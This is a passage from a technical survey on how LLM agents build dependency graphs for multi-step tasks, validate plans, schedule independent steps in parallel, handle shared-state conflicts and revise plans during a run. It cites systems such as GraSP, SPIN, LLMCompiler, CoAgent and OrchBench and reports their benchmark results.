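GraSP, which labels its edges as data, state or order, builds its graph from stored skills. A skill is a reusable routine with a description of what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterward. A model proposes the skills for the task and fills in their arguments. The software then examines every ordered pair of steps, so a six-step plan requires 30 comparisons.

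For each pair of steps (u, v), the software adds a state edge if an effect of u satisfies a precondition of v, and a data edge if an output of u fills an input of v. It also adds any order edges and removes cycles. If it cannot build a valid graph, the agent falls back to a ReAct loop.

Stored skills, like tool descriptions, can miss dependencies specific to one job, because a skill's preconditions cover only what it always needs. A general skill for checking delivery terms might have the precondition "a supplier is known", which is true from the start. The software would add D → E only if the model had already chosen D's output as the supplier to check.

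Using DeepSeek V3.2, Xia and colleagues measured how much the graph contributes to performance on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments). Scores are out of 100.

| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct without skills | 66.4 | 69.9 |
| ReAct with a flat list of skills | 74.9 | 79.6 |
| GraSP with the skills in sequence, no graph | 76.8 | 81.5 |
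| Full GraSP | 80.6 | 84.9 |

Removing the graph lowered scores by 3.8 points on ALFWorld and 3.4 on ScienceWorld. Xia and colleagues call graph construction the most critical component, but adding the skills to plain ReAct made a bigger difference, raising scores by 8.5 and 9.7 points.

Besides ordering steps, the graph may help by removing some needless ones, because a retrieved skill that connects to nothing drops out of the plan. The flat list scored best, at 74.9, with three retrieved skills and got worse as irrelevant ones were added. GraSP still scored 79.4 with eight. Xia and colleagues credit this filtering for the difference, although GraSP's ability to repair a failing plan could account for some of it.

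### Checking the draft

A program can check the form of a draft plan before any step runs, whatever method produced the draft. SPIN's validator requires every step to have a task, an agent, a dependency line and an expected output, with the steps numbered in order from 1. Every agent must be on a list of real agents. A step may depend only on steps with lower numbers, which rules out cycles and references to nonexistent steps. If the draft breaks a rule, the software returns the errors to the planner for correction, up to a fixed number of times.

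Ozaki and Patel compared the validity of 141 plans from each of five models, with and without this process.

| Model | Valid without validation and repair | Valid with validation and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.5% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1% | 17.0% |
| Mistral Medium | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Granite 4 Small | 94.3% | 100% |

Two models reached 100%, one improved but still failed most of the time, and the two Mistral models did not improve. A validator's error messages help only if the planner can fix the errors. The most common errors were clerical, such as unequal numbers of task and agent lines, invented agent names and skipped step numbers.

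A plan can satisfy all these rules and still have the wrong edges. The Chiller 9 plan does, and so would a supplier plan with A → B added or D → E missing. Wei accepts that structural checks cannot find a missing dependency, and relies on noticing it during the run, when a step receives an input that breaks its stated requirements. That would catch an empty placeholder but not supplier 1's delivery terms, which are valid data about the wrong company.

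A second model can check a graph for errors of meaning. To build its benchmark problems, *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) had one model draft each graph while one judge checked its format and another checked how it divided the work and what could run in parallel. The drafting model revised the graph until both judges approved. Unlike SPIN's validator, a judge could flag an unnecessary dependency, such as making supplier 2's prices wait for supplier 1's, but it could also share the planner's mistaken assumptions.

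SPIN removes unnecessary steps in a different way. It uses its repair prompt to instruct the planner to use as few tasks as possible. It then considers the first step alone, the first two steps, and so on. For each partial plan, one model predicts what the agents would return, and another judges whether that would be enough to answer the request. If so, SPIN drops the remaining steps.

On 261 maintenance scenarios from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, SPIN reduced the number of executed tasks from 1,061 to 623 and the average run time from 198 to 144 seconds. The "accomplished" score rose from 0.638 to 0.706, but this is a rate per task, so it could have risen because SPIN dropped tasks that tend to fail, even if it answered no more requests. A comparison of 95 scenarios, in which a model labeled the failures, offers some reassurance. The share of runs that ended too soon was 25% with or without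 SPIN, while the share that repeated steps fell from 36% to 11%.

Ozaki and Patel did not test a version that validates each plan and then executes all of it, so their experiments do not separate the effect of validation from that of stopping early. The closest version they ran, which had weakened stopping, averaged 2.87 tasks per run, against 2.39 for full SPIN and 4.07 for the original system. This suggests that much of the saving came from shorter plans rather than from stopping partway through them, though the comparison is rough because the weakened version ran on only 141 scenarios. The weakened version's accomplished score was 0.619, so there is no sign that valid, shorter plans raised the score by themselves.

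### How often agents still get edges wrong

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but agents in 2026 still make both kinds of mistake. The best evidence comes from *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested coding agents on 112 long programming tasks drawn from university projects, the histories of open-source software and the code behind series of research papers. The tasks divide into about 47 units on average, each with its own tests.

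Li and colleagues derived the reference edges from the finished code. They linked two units only if there was clear evidence of a dependency, such as the later unit editing the same part of a file as the earlier one or calling a function it introduced. They gave the agents the requirements for each unit but not the edges, then compared the agents' recorded plans with the reference graph.

| Agent | Edge F1 | Width of plan relative to reference |
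|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.71 | 1.08 |
| Codex | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| OpenHands | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| SWE-agent | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| mini-swe-agent | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The width of a plan reflects how much work it would run in parallel. Claude Code and Codex, the commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, planned slightly more parallel work than the reference allows. Li and colleagues attribute most of the excess to missing prerequisites and a little to valid alternative ways of dividing the task, such as checking both suppliers' terms at once. The three open-source agents in the lower half of the table planned too little parallel work, arranging the steps almost in a single chain.

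The scores probably exaggerate the number of false edges. Li and colleagues describe their reference graph as a lower bound, because it can miss dependencies that run through configuration files or data formats. If an agent correctly drew one of these, the scoring would count it as a false edge. Missing edges are more likely to be real errors, because evidence supports every edge in the reference graph.

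It is less clear how much these errors affect the result. When all six agents used the same model, GPT-5.4, and could continue after stopping early, Codex completed 18.8% of the tasks, Claude Code 17.9% and mini-swe-agent 7.1%. The agents with better plans generally did better, but they also differ in how they manage memory, run tests and recover from errors. The paper does not test how much giving an agent the correct graph would help on its own.

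GPT-4's near-human score on everyday tasks is consistent with these results. Most people know that dough must be rolled before it goes in the oven, and a model can learn this from their writing. But a coding agent planning 47 units has to predict which functions will call which others before it has written them. Dependencies are much easier to find after the steps have been carried out. The main method in *TraceCompiler* links each step to any earlier step that produced a value it used, and it recovered 248 of 250 edges on 48 finished conversations.

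## Running independent steps at the same time

Once a plan's dependencies are recorded as edges, ordinary software can run it without calling the model to choose each next step. How much time this saves depends on the graph and the number of workers. Running steps in parallel is safe only if steps with no edge between them really are independent.

### The scheduling loop

The scheduler repeats four operations until every node has finished:

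1. Compute the ready frontier.
2. While a worker is free and the frontier is not empty, pick a ready node, replace its placeholders with the results they refer to, and start it.
3. Wait until a running node finishes.
4. Store the result, mark the node as finished, and go back to the first operation.

With three workers, the loop finishes the supplier job in the 16 minutes worked out earlier.

A scheduler also has to deal with steps that fail or never finish. In the personal assistant that *SemaClaw* (2026) describes, the scheduler first marks every task that has exceeded its time limit. It then starts each task whose dependencies have all finished, failed or timed out, so a single failure cannot hold up the rest of the graph. TIPEX, the system described in *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Xu, Tian and Jiang, 2026), is stricter. After a limited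 number of retries, it stops the chain of steps that needed the failed result and lets the other branches continue. The better rule depends on whether a partial result is useful. A table of five restaurants is still useful with one row missing, but step D cannot compare two suppliers if it has prices for only one.

Some schedulers work in waves, starting all the ready nodes together and recomputing the frontier only after all of them have finished. This makes no difference to the supplier job, because D needs everything in the first wave. But suppose supplier 1's price list needs a 5-minute translation before the comparison. A scheduler that starts each node as soon as it is ready begins the translation at minute 4, when A finishes, and the memo is ready at minute 19. A wave scheduler doesn't begin the translation until minute 6, when B finishes, even though the translation doesn't depend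 on B, and the memo is ready at minute 21.

A wave lasts as long as its slowest step, so running steps in waves wastes time when their durations vary a lot. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) compares three parallel model calls to rolling three dice and keeping the highest. One die averages 3.5, but the highest of three averages 4.96. A node that needs all three results has to wait for the slowest call under any scheduler, but in waves every other branch has to wait for it too.

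Waves are simpler to program, though, and they can add very little time. *SPOQ* (2026) tested a wave scheduler for software-engineering agents on dummy tasks that only slept for a fixed time. On five graphs, the runs took between 1.03 and 1.11 times as long as the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps. This was an easy test because fixed sleeps leave out the unpredictable delays that make waves slow. When the tasks made real calls to a model on a server with few slots, the runs took between 2.7 and 12.9 times as long as the critical path. Most of that slowdown came from the shortage of slots. For example, even a perfect scheduler needs ten rounds to run 20 equal, independent calls on two slots.

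### Steps that share files, accounts or pages

The frontier reflects only the edges the planner drew. Two nodes with no data passing between them can still interfere if they use the same file, account or web page. In a small test for *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time, and in all 20 trials each write silently replaced the one before it.

Giving each worker its own things to write prevents overwriting, but one step can still depend on another. *CoAgent* describes a run in which two agents worked on the same live cluster of servers. A faulty update had left three services running the wrong image (the packaged program a service runs). A repair agent had to find and fix every affected service. Meanwhile, a release agent had to create a trial copy of one of the three, using whatever image that service was running.

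The repair agent listed the services before the trial copy existed. The release agent read the faulty image and built the copy from it, and about two seconds later the repair agent fixed the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty image and would have received live traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up with the right image. The agents never wrote to the same object, but each relied on information that the other then made out of date.

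The rule Kovalenko and Redchych borrow from compilers would catch this conflict, because the repair writes something the release agent reads. But the planner would have to know beforehand what each agent was going to read, which is hard when the worker is an agent that searches entire folders and decides what to open as it goes.

Databases have long dealt with the same problem, but their methods work badly for agents. *CoAgent* tested several of them on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, with ten trials per pair. Agents with no coordination finished about 1.5 times as fast as agents working one after the other, but only 13% of the trials ended in a correct state. Because the tasks were designed to conflict, this is not the failure rate to expect in ordinary work. Locks, which make an agent wait for anything another agent is using, cut the speedup to 1.04 times. The agents read so widely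 that they kept blocking each other, often in a deadlock. Another standard method lets both agents run and restarts one if they conflict. It was slower than doing the tasks in sequence and used 83% more tokens, because each restart threw away minutes of work.

*CoAgent*'s own method lets the agents run at the same time and notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent then decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. In the server example, the release agent replaced the image in its copy and kept everything else. This method was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in sequence and used 15% more tokens. In five of the 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a notification was relevant to its task. The software can undo most writes that land in the wrong order, but it can't unsend an email, so it delays emails and payments until the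 agents that come earlier in a preset order have finished.

When the workers share only files, a simpler check may be enough. The system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) records the version of each file an agent reads. If one of those files has changed by the time the agent writes, the system rejects the write and returns the current state so the agent can retry. This works only if the system detects every read. According to *CoAgent*, S-Bus relies on a similar record but could not detect 74% of the reads in coding tests.

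Developers can also give each worker a separate copy of the files and merge the copies later. Merging software can detect that two workers edited the same line, but the merged code may still not compile. Developers usually cannot copy a live database or server cluster.

If the planner notices a conflict in advance, an edge avoids all this, at the cost of whatever time the overlap would have saved.

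### How much time parallel work can save

Let W be the total work, L the length of the critical path and m the number of workers. For any schedule, the running time T satisfies

T ≥ max(W/m, L)

In one minute, m workers can do at most m minutes of work, so the job takes at least W/m. It also takes at least L, because the steps on the critical path must run one after another however many workers there are.

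In the supplier job, W is 21 minutes. The critical path is B → D → E → F, so L is 6 + 2 + 5 + 3 = 16 minutes. The speedup over a single worker therefore cannot exceed 21/16, or about 1.31. Using more than two workers would not shorten the job. To finish in under 16 minutes, the planner has to change the steps, as in the version that checks both suppliers' delivery terms from the start and finishes at minute 11.

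Two workers can finish the job in 16 minutes, but only if they start with the right steps. If they start with A and B, the worker that finishes A can do C before D starts at minute 6. Starting with A and C instead delays B until minute 1 and D until minute 7, so the job takes 17 minutes.

A greedy scheduler never leaves a worker idle while a node is ready. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, worked out how badly such a scheduler can do. He, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the Response Time of DAG Tasks Using Long Paths*, state a bound that Graham published three years later, which is equivalent to

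T ≤ W/m + (1 − 1/m)L

For the supplier job with two workers, this gives 10.5 + 8 = 18.5 minutes.

We can see why the bound holds by tracing back from the last step to finish, each time to the predecessor that finished last. In the 17-minute schedule, this gives the chain F, E, D, B. Whenever no step in the chain is running, the next one to run is waiting only for a worker, so all m workers must be busy with other steps. If the chain has the full length L, the other steps total W − L minutes of work and can keep all the workers busy for at most (W − L)/m minutes. The schedule therefore takes at most L + (W − L)/m minutes, which rearranges to the bound. A shorter chain lowers this limit.

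In the 17-minute schedule, B waited one minute while A and C occupied both workers. The bound allows for 2.5 minutes of waiting because it divides the five minutes of A and C evenly between the workers, which is impossible in practice because A alone takes four minutes. A tighter bound by He and colleagues takes several long chains into account instead of one.

Lecture notes from the University of Illinois use lower bounds like those above to prove that a greedy schedule never takes more than 2 − 1/m times as long as the best possible one, or 1.5 times for two workers. The scheduler does not need to know any durations in advance, which is useful because nobody knows how long a web search will take. Wei points out the connection to agents but claims the guarantee only for steps of roughly constant length, which seems too cautious because the bound holds for any durations. The more serious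 limitation is that the bound assumes a fixed amount of work and interchangeable workers. An agent adds to W when it pursues an approach that fails, and some workers may be better than others at a particular step.

Graham showed that under greedy scheduling, adding workers, shortening steps or removing dependencies can make a job take longer. In the supplier job, for example, a scheduler with two workers might always consider the steps in the order A, C, B. If the planner has added a false edge A → C, the scheduler cannot start C until A finishes, so it starts A and B, and the job takes 16 minutes. If the planner removes the false edge, the scheduler starts A and C, and the job takes 17 minutes.

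The scheduler can avoid this problem by starting whichever ready node heads the longest remaining chain. That chain is 16 minutes for B, 14 for A and 11 for C, so the scheduler would start B and A. Graham proved that this rule does not always find the best schedule either. It also needs estimates of the durations, although rough ones would do here.

The planner's calls also take time. Suppose it spends a minute reviewing the results after each of B, D and E, and the next step cannot start until the review is over. All three reviews fall on the critical path, so the job takes 19 minutes instead of 16. Reviews of A and C would add no time because they would end before B does.

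### From dataflow agents to LLMCompiler

Agents ran plans in this way long before language models could write them. *An Expressive Language and Efficient Execution System for Software Agents* (Barish and Knoblock, 2005) describes THESEUS, which followed human-written plans to gather information from websites. The idea came from dataflow computing, a 1970s design in which an instruction runs when its inputs arrive rather than in a fixed order. A THESEUS plan was a graph of operations, such as fetching a page or filtering a table. If one operation had to wait for another but didn't use its data, the plan's writer added a signal between them. A fixed pool of threads ran the operations, which waited in a queue when no thread was free.

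THESEUS also passed on results one row at a time, so an operation could begin before its predecessor had finished. Barish and Knoblock give the example of a satellite image that takes one minute to download and one minute for each of two kinds of processing. Running all three steps in sequence takes three minutes. Running the two kinds of processing in parallel after the download takes two. If both process the image as it arrives, the whole job could take little more than one minute. The critical path therefore sets the minimum running time only when each step has to wait for the whole of the previous result, as in the plan graphs described so far.

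In one test, THESEUS searched a property website that spread 72 houses over 12 pages. It followed the link to each next page while still fetching details of the houses it had already found, and returned the first house in about 1.9 seconds. Barish and Knoblock estimated that handling one page at a time would have taken 38 seconds in total.

LLMCompiler (Kim et al., 2023) uses a language model to write the plan. If a user asks how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's, the Function Calling Planner writes a search for each company and a calculation that uses both results through the placeholders `$1` and `$2`. The Task Fetching Unit, which needs no language model, sends both searches to the Executor at once. When the results arrive, it substitutes them for the placeholders and sends the calculation. The Executor runs the tasks it receives in parallel, using tools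 that can be simple functions or agents. A language model then writes the answer from the combined results. The developer only has to supply descriptions of the tools, but can also add example plans.

LLMCompiler can stream its plan, starting each task as soon as the planner has written it and its dependencies have finished. Without streaming, the tools sit idle until the whole plan is written, which takes a while if the plan is long. Streaming made LLMCompiler up to 1.3 times as fast on questions that used a slow calculation tool, because the planner could write later tasks while the tool was working. It helped less when the tools were quick searches.

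Kim and colleagues used three sets of questions to compare LLMCompiler with ReAct and with OpenAI's parallel function calling, a then-new feature that let a model request several calls in one turn. The HotpotQA questions needed two independent searches. The film questions asked which of four films most resembled four others, and needed eight independent searches. The 113 ParallelQA questions, which Kim's team wrote, needed searches followed by calculations that used the results. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the first two sets and GPT-4 Turbo for ParallelQA.

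| Questions | Method | Correct | Seconds per question | Dollars per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | ReAct | 62.5% | 7.1 | 5.00 |
| HotpotQA | OpenAI parallel calls | 62.1% | 4.4 | 2.66 |
| HotpotQA | LLMCompiler | 62.0% | 4.0 | 1.47 |
| Films | ReAct | 72.5% | 20.5 | 20.46 |
| Films | OpenAI parallel calls | 77.0% | 7.4 | 6.14 |
| Films | LLMCompiler | 77.1% | 5.5 | 3.04 |
| ParallelQA | ReAct | 89.1% | 35.9 | 480 |
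| ParallelQA | OpenAI parallel calls | 87.3% | 19.3 | 260 |
| ParallelQA | LLMCompiler | 89.4% | 16.7 | 103 |

LLMCompiler was between 1.8 and 3.7 times as fast as ReAct, but OpenAI's parallel calls achieved most of that gain without a graph. On ParallelQA, the graph reduced the time by a further 13% and had a larger effect on cost. To compare health spending in Florida and New York, a model making parallel calls has to be called again after the searches and after the sums, while LLMCompiler plans everything in one call. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the saving to their shorter prompt, whose examples contain plans but no results. ReAct's reported cost on HotpotQA also looks too high. ReAct read 2,900 tokens per question and LLMCompiler read 1,300, so at the same prices ReAct would cost a little over twice as much, not 3.4 times as much.

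Accuracy hardly changed on HotpotQA or ParallelQA. On the film task, ReAct tended to repeat searches or stop before it had looked everything up, even after the researchers adjusted its prompt to discourage this. The repetition was worse in a weaker model, Llama 2 70B, which repeated calls on about a fifth of the ParallelQA questions. LLMCompiler raised that model's ParallelQA accuracy from 59.6% to 68.1%. All these results come from old models, and the accuracy gap may well have closed since.

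Some jobs cannot be fully planned in advance. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 2, 4, 4 and 7, for example, 7 − 4 = 3 and 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. In a method called Tree of Thoughts, a model proposes first moves, judges which are promising, and continues from those. The planner cannot write the second round until it has the results of the first. LLMCompiler therefore plans one round at a time, runs the proposals and judgments in parallel, and calls the planner again if no solution has been found. On 100 games with GPT-4, the average time fell from 241 seconds to 84, and the success rate was about the same (75% against 74%).

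Parallel calls can also leave time for a more thorough search. On WebShop, a simulated online store, LLMCompiler opened all of the roughly ten products that a search returned, while ReAct tended to buy before it had looked at enough of them. With GPT-4, LLMCompiler took 27 seconds and bought the right item 56% of the time, compared with 20 seconds and 35% for ReAct.

### Rival attempts

The parallel steps so far have all been ones the job needs, which Wei calls constructive parallelism. In competitive parallelism, a system runs several attempts at the same task and keeps only one. The `needs` field of the supplier plan can express only constructive parallelism, because every node it lists must finish. Competitive parallelism needs a join that lets the next step start when one predecessor succeeds, which Wei labels `any_of`. Wei leaves competitive parallelism out of the proposed design to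 keep the design easier to control, although the paper's bug-fix example runs two patches at once and keeps whichever works first.

When running times vary, a system that waits for everything tends to finish later, but one that can stop at the first success tends to finish sooner. For example, if three attempts each take as many minutes as the roll of a die, the slowest takes 4.96 minutes on average and the fastest takes 2.04. Attempts that use different plans can also avoid the limit set by one plan's critical path, because L applies only to that plan and another plan for the same job may have a shorter path.

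In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran several teams of agents at once, each with a different plan, on tasks where every step depends on the last and so steps within one plan can't run in parallel. One task required the coordinates of US presidents' birthplaces. A team could scroll through Wikipedia and recall the coordinates from the model's memory, search the web for each city, or write a short program to look them all up. The program was the fastest. In their illustration, the team searching city by city gave up early and got the wrong answer, which shows that accepting the first team's answer is risky.

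On 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, three rival teams using GPT-4o finished 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as one team and solved about as many tasks, at 1.7 to 1.8 times the cost. The system stopped the other teams once one had answered, which kept the cost from tripling. Five teams were 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast, at 2.2 to 2.6 times the cost. When the system instead waited for all three teams and had a model weigh their answers, it solved nine more tasks on average, but this cost about three times as much as one team and was usually slower. Telling the teams to use different plans worked no better than asking for a plan several times, probably because this added needless steps to some plans.

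Xu, Tian and Jiang found that stopping at the first answer can be a mistake. Their TIPEX system also ran three attempts at GAIA tasks, using the model Qwen-Plus. The table shows accuracy and average time when the system instructed the model to use different methods across attempts.

| Rule | Easiest tasks | Middle level | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.2%, 230 s | 25.8%, 320 s | 9.2%, 772 s |
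| Take the first valid answer | 35.7%, 201 s | 25.0%, 194 s | 8.5%, 258 s |
| Choose from the first two | 56.5%, 224 s | 32.0%, 262 s | 10.0%, 268 s |
| Choose from all three | 51.9%, 338 s | 38.7%, 282 s | 11.5%, 401 s |

An answer counted as valid if it was well formed and the attempt ended without an error, so a quick wrong answer could pass. Waiting for a second attempt and having a model choose between the two was more accurate than a single attempt at every level, and took less time. But the model did not always choose well. On the middle level, at least one of the three attempts was right 48.4% of the time, while the system answered correctly only 38.7% of the time. The comparison with a single attempt also does not isolate the effect of running competing attempts, because TIPEX ran independent steps in parallel within each attempt.

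Rival attempts are best for work that only gathers information. Two rival patches to the same program need separate copies of the code, or one will overwrite the other. If three rival attempts each try to book a flight, the user may end up with three tickets, so a system should choose one attempt before booking.

### Scoring schedules by simulation

Comparing schedules by running real agents is expensive, and the results depend on both the quality of the plan and how well the agents carry it out. Ren and colleagues designed OrchBench to separate these two effects. It gives a model a graph with fixed steps, edges and durations. The model assigns each step to an agent and specifies how much of each result to pass to the agents that need it. A simulator then works out the outcome without running any agents.

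In the simulator, a step starts when its predecessors have finished and its assigned agent is free. If the plan forgets to pass on a result that another agent needs, the simulator halves that result's contribution to the quality of the next step. Agents can hold only a limited amount of text, and compressing it to fit also lowers quality. The final score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

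- the quality of the final results
- L/T, the critical path divided by the time the plan took
- the tokens a single agent would use divided by the tokens the plan used, capped at 1

For example, the 17-minute schedule for the supplier job would score 16/17, or 0.94, on time.

Nine models planned graphs of 10 to 100 steps, and none was best at every size. Their time scores were between 0.64 and 0.74 for graphs of 10 steps but between 0.36 and 0.41 for graphs of 100, although they used about 60 agents for the larger graphs. One likely reason is that the models had to assign every step to an agent in advance, so a step can wait for a busy agent while another agent is idle. When that happens, the schedule is no longer greedy and Graham's guarantee does not apply.

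When Ren and colleagues raised the maximum number of agents from 16 to 64, the plans used more than twice as many agents but scored almost the same. The advantage over a single agent shrank when each agent could hold more text. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, several agents scored 0.73 for quality and a single agent scored 0.42, because the single agent had to keep compressing its notes. With 128,000 tokens, the scores were almost equal, at 0.86 and 0.85.

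Ren and colleagues conclude that passing on information matters more than the number of agents. On graphs of 100 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted fewer than 0.1 transfers per plan on average, while the worst model omitted 22.7. Across the models, quality rose with the share of transfers included and had almost no relation to the number of agents. The link between transfers and quality is partly built in, because the simulator lowers quality whenever a transfer is missing. A test with real agents on 20 tasks is more convincing. When the researchers used the simulator to add at most one transfer to each plan, the average score rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5.

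OrchBench is less useful for predicting speed. Across six models, its overall scores correlated fairly well with the quality of real work in Claude Code (r = 0.82), although leaving out one model could lower the correlation to 0.42 or raise it to 0.95. Simulated time did not predict real time (r = −0.26). Ren and colleagues explain that real durations depend heavily on the software that runs the agents. A developer could use the simulator to find missing transfers without running the plan, but would have to run it to learn how long it takes.

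## Judging progress while the plan runs

A scheduler checks only that each node has finished, not what it produced, so it can run a graph to the end even if the graph stopped making sense halfway through. In progress reflection, the planner checks during the run what the finished nodes achieved and whether the remaining plan still leads to the goal.

### Success, findings and the rest of the plan

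After a node finishes, the planner has three questions to answer:

- Did the node do what its instruction asked?
- What did it reveal?
- Does the rest of the plan still lead to the goal?

Suppose B returns supplier 2's price page at minute 6, as planned. The page shows a price and, below it, a notice that supplier 2 has discontinued the product. B has succeeded, because it found the right page and price. The scheduler substitutes the old price for `$B.prices`, D finds that supplier 2 is cheaper, E checks its delivery terms, and F recommends a product that supplier 2 no longer sells. All six nodes finish without an error, even though the plan stopped being valid at minute 6, when B's finding left only one supplier to compare.

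A node can also fail while the plan remains sound. If supplier 2's website is down, B fails, but the outage isn't evidence about the product, and the plan still works once B has run again. A planner that checked only whether nodes succeeded would react to the outage and miss the discontinued product. DAGent's status labels would not be enough by themselves either, because B would presumably count as a Success even when the product is discontinued.

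### When to check

Checking less often saves time and planner calls but lets the agent work longer on a broken plan. The table compares four policies on the supplier job, ignoring the time the checks take.

| When the planner checks | Checks in a normal run | If supplier 1 has dropped the product, planner learns at | If supplier 2 has dropped it, planner learns at |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each node | 6 | minute 4 | minute 6 |
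| After each wave | 4 | minute 6 | minute 6 |
| After every four nodes | 1 | minute 8 | minute 8 |
| Only when a node fails | 0 | never | never |

Checking after each node gives the planner two extra minutes to look for a third supplier if supplier 1 is the problem. In a normal run, most of those six checks would find nothing. Checking only on failure adds no work to a normal run, but it misses any node that succeeds and returns an unfavorable result.

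*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines frequent small checks with occasional wider ones. In its system, Task-Decoupled Planning, a planner called the Supervisor writes a graph of subtasks, and other model calls carry out each subtask one action at a time. After every action, the Supervisor marks the subtask as completed, failed or needing more steps. It also decides whether to change the plan for that subtask, with instructions in its prompt to do so only for serious problems, such as actions that keep failing.

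The wider check, Self-Revision, happens after a whole batch of ready subtasks has finished. The Supervisor reads the history, works out what remains to be done, and compares this with the waiting subtasks. It can then add, remove or reword subtasks. Rewording is useful even when nothing has gone wrong. For example, once an early subtask has chosen two cities, Self-Revision can add their names to the instructions for the hotel search.

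In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user wants a five-day trip from Colorado Springs to two cities in Illinois for at most $1,900. While planning the flights, the agent finds no return flight from Peoria on the planned date. It looks for other transport within the flight subtask while the hotel search continues. Li and colleagues present keeping the problem within one subtask as an advantage. However, the missing flight might also be a reason to choose a different city, and any replacement transport has to be paid for from the same $1,900. The model planning the flights does not receive the hotel search results, so Self-Revision would have to detect any conflict.

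The subtasks in a batch do not depend on one another, but Task-Decoupled Planning does not appear to run them in parallel. The published algorithm works through them one at a time, counts all their actions toward a single limit, and starts Self-Revision after the last one. This can delay the wider check. On the supplier job, if A found at minute 4 that supplier 1 had dropped the product, Self-Revision would not start until the last fetch ended at minute 11.

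Li and colleagues compared their system with three others on 100 HotpotQA questions and 100 ScienceWorld tasks. "One-shot plan" is a plan that never changes, and Plan-and-Act revises a single plan for the whole task.

| Method | HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 | HotpotQA, GPT-4o | ScienceWorld, DeepSeek-V3.2 | ScienceWorld, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 72% | 73% | 58.3 | 50.6 |
| One-shot plan | 55% | 61% | 39.3 | 38.8 |
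| Plan-and-Act | 57% | 48% | 45.4 | 49.7 |
| Task-Decoupled Planning | 73% | 69% | 56.2 | 53.2 |

Task-Decoupled Planning clearly beat the fixed plan but was only about level with ReAct, which has no plan to revise. On 120 travel-planning tasks, it satisfied every constraint in one task with DeepSeek-V3.2 and in none with GPT-4o, and no other method did so in more than three. It produced 70% to 82% fewer output tokens than Plan-and-Act on HotpotQA and ScienceWorld, but that figure excludes input tokens, which could be considerable when the Supervisor reviews every action. Li and colleagues did not test the system without Self-Revision, so it is unclear how much this wider check contributed.

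### Checking at intervals

*Flash-Searcher* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a web research agent that updates its graph at regular intervals. The agent divides a question into up to five goals and works on them in parallel. Every seven to nine model turns, each of which may include several tool calls, it summarizes its progress on each goal, removes the completed parts of the graph, rechecks the remaining dependencies and adds any subtasks it needs. It also updates the graph between these times if it detects that a path is blocked or no longer leads toward the goal.

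Qin and colleagues compared Flash-Searcher with a ReAct agent, which works one step at a time. Both used the same model (GPT-5-mini), tools and basic prompts. Each cell gives the ReAct result followed by Flash-Searcher's.

| Questions | Correct | Average steps | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-100 | 31% → 36% | 40.6 → 20.8 | 14.6 → 9.6 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 66% → 71% | 18.2 → 11.4 | 8.5 → 4.9 |
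| GAIA | 69.9% → 80.6% | 12.1 → 7.4 | 4.7 → 3.3 |

Flash-Searcher was faster and more accurate on all three sets, but the scheduled updates probably had little to do with its largest gain in accuracy, which was on GAIA. The average GAIA run lasted 7.4 steps, so many runs must have ended before the first update was due. An average BrowseComp-100 run would have included about two updates. The comparison tests the whole system, including its parallel searches, and does not isolate the value of checking progress.

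The best interval between plan updates is also unclear. A short one lets the agent adapt sooner, while a long one saves model calls. *Search More, Think Less* (Chen et al., 2026) describes a similar agent that updates its plan every five steps. If the history fills the model's 128,000-token limit before the agent has a confirmed answer, the agent makes an extra update, discards everything before the new plan and continues from there. When Liu, Sun and Tan tested Flash-Searcher against DAGent, they shortened its interval to four steps so that each summary would fit within a smaller limit. Regular updates therefore help keep the agent's history short, and the right interval depends partly on the model's token limit.

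Chen and colleagues also varied the maximum number of steps on BrowseComp. Successful runs typically ended after a similar number of steps whatever the limit, while most failed runs continued until they reached it. Raising the limit from 100 to 300 steps increased accuracy from about 44% to 48.6%. They take this to mean that the agent keeps exploring when a question is hard, which gives it time to correct a poor search direction. However, a failed run can include up to 60 plan updates, none of which ends the run.

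### Testing the judgment itself

An agent can misjudge a result and still reach the right answer, so final scores are a poor test of how well it judges its progress. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests this more directly by giving a model the plan graph and latest tool results from a run in which something has gone wrong. The model must write an assessment of the situation and an updated graph.

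The benchmark has 10,626 of these cases, covering 14 types of error in three groups:

- **Structure:** a wrong dependency, a missing dependency, dependent steps set to run in parallel, or independent steps set to run in sequence.
- **Inputs:** an unknown parameter name, a missing parameter, a value of the wrong type, or an impossible value such as February 32.
- **Tools:** a nonexistent tool, an unsuitable tool, a missing call, an unnecessary call, an empty result, or a timeout.

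About a quarter of the cases come from real runs. Guan and colleagues made the rest by inserting errors into correct runs. In the 4,033 Level 1 cases, the error occurs in the round just before the model takes over. In the 6,593 Level 2 cases, errors have persisted or accumulated over several rounds.

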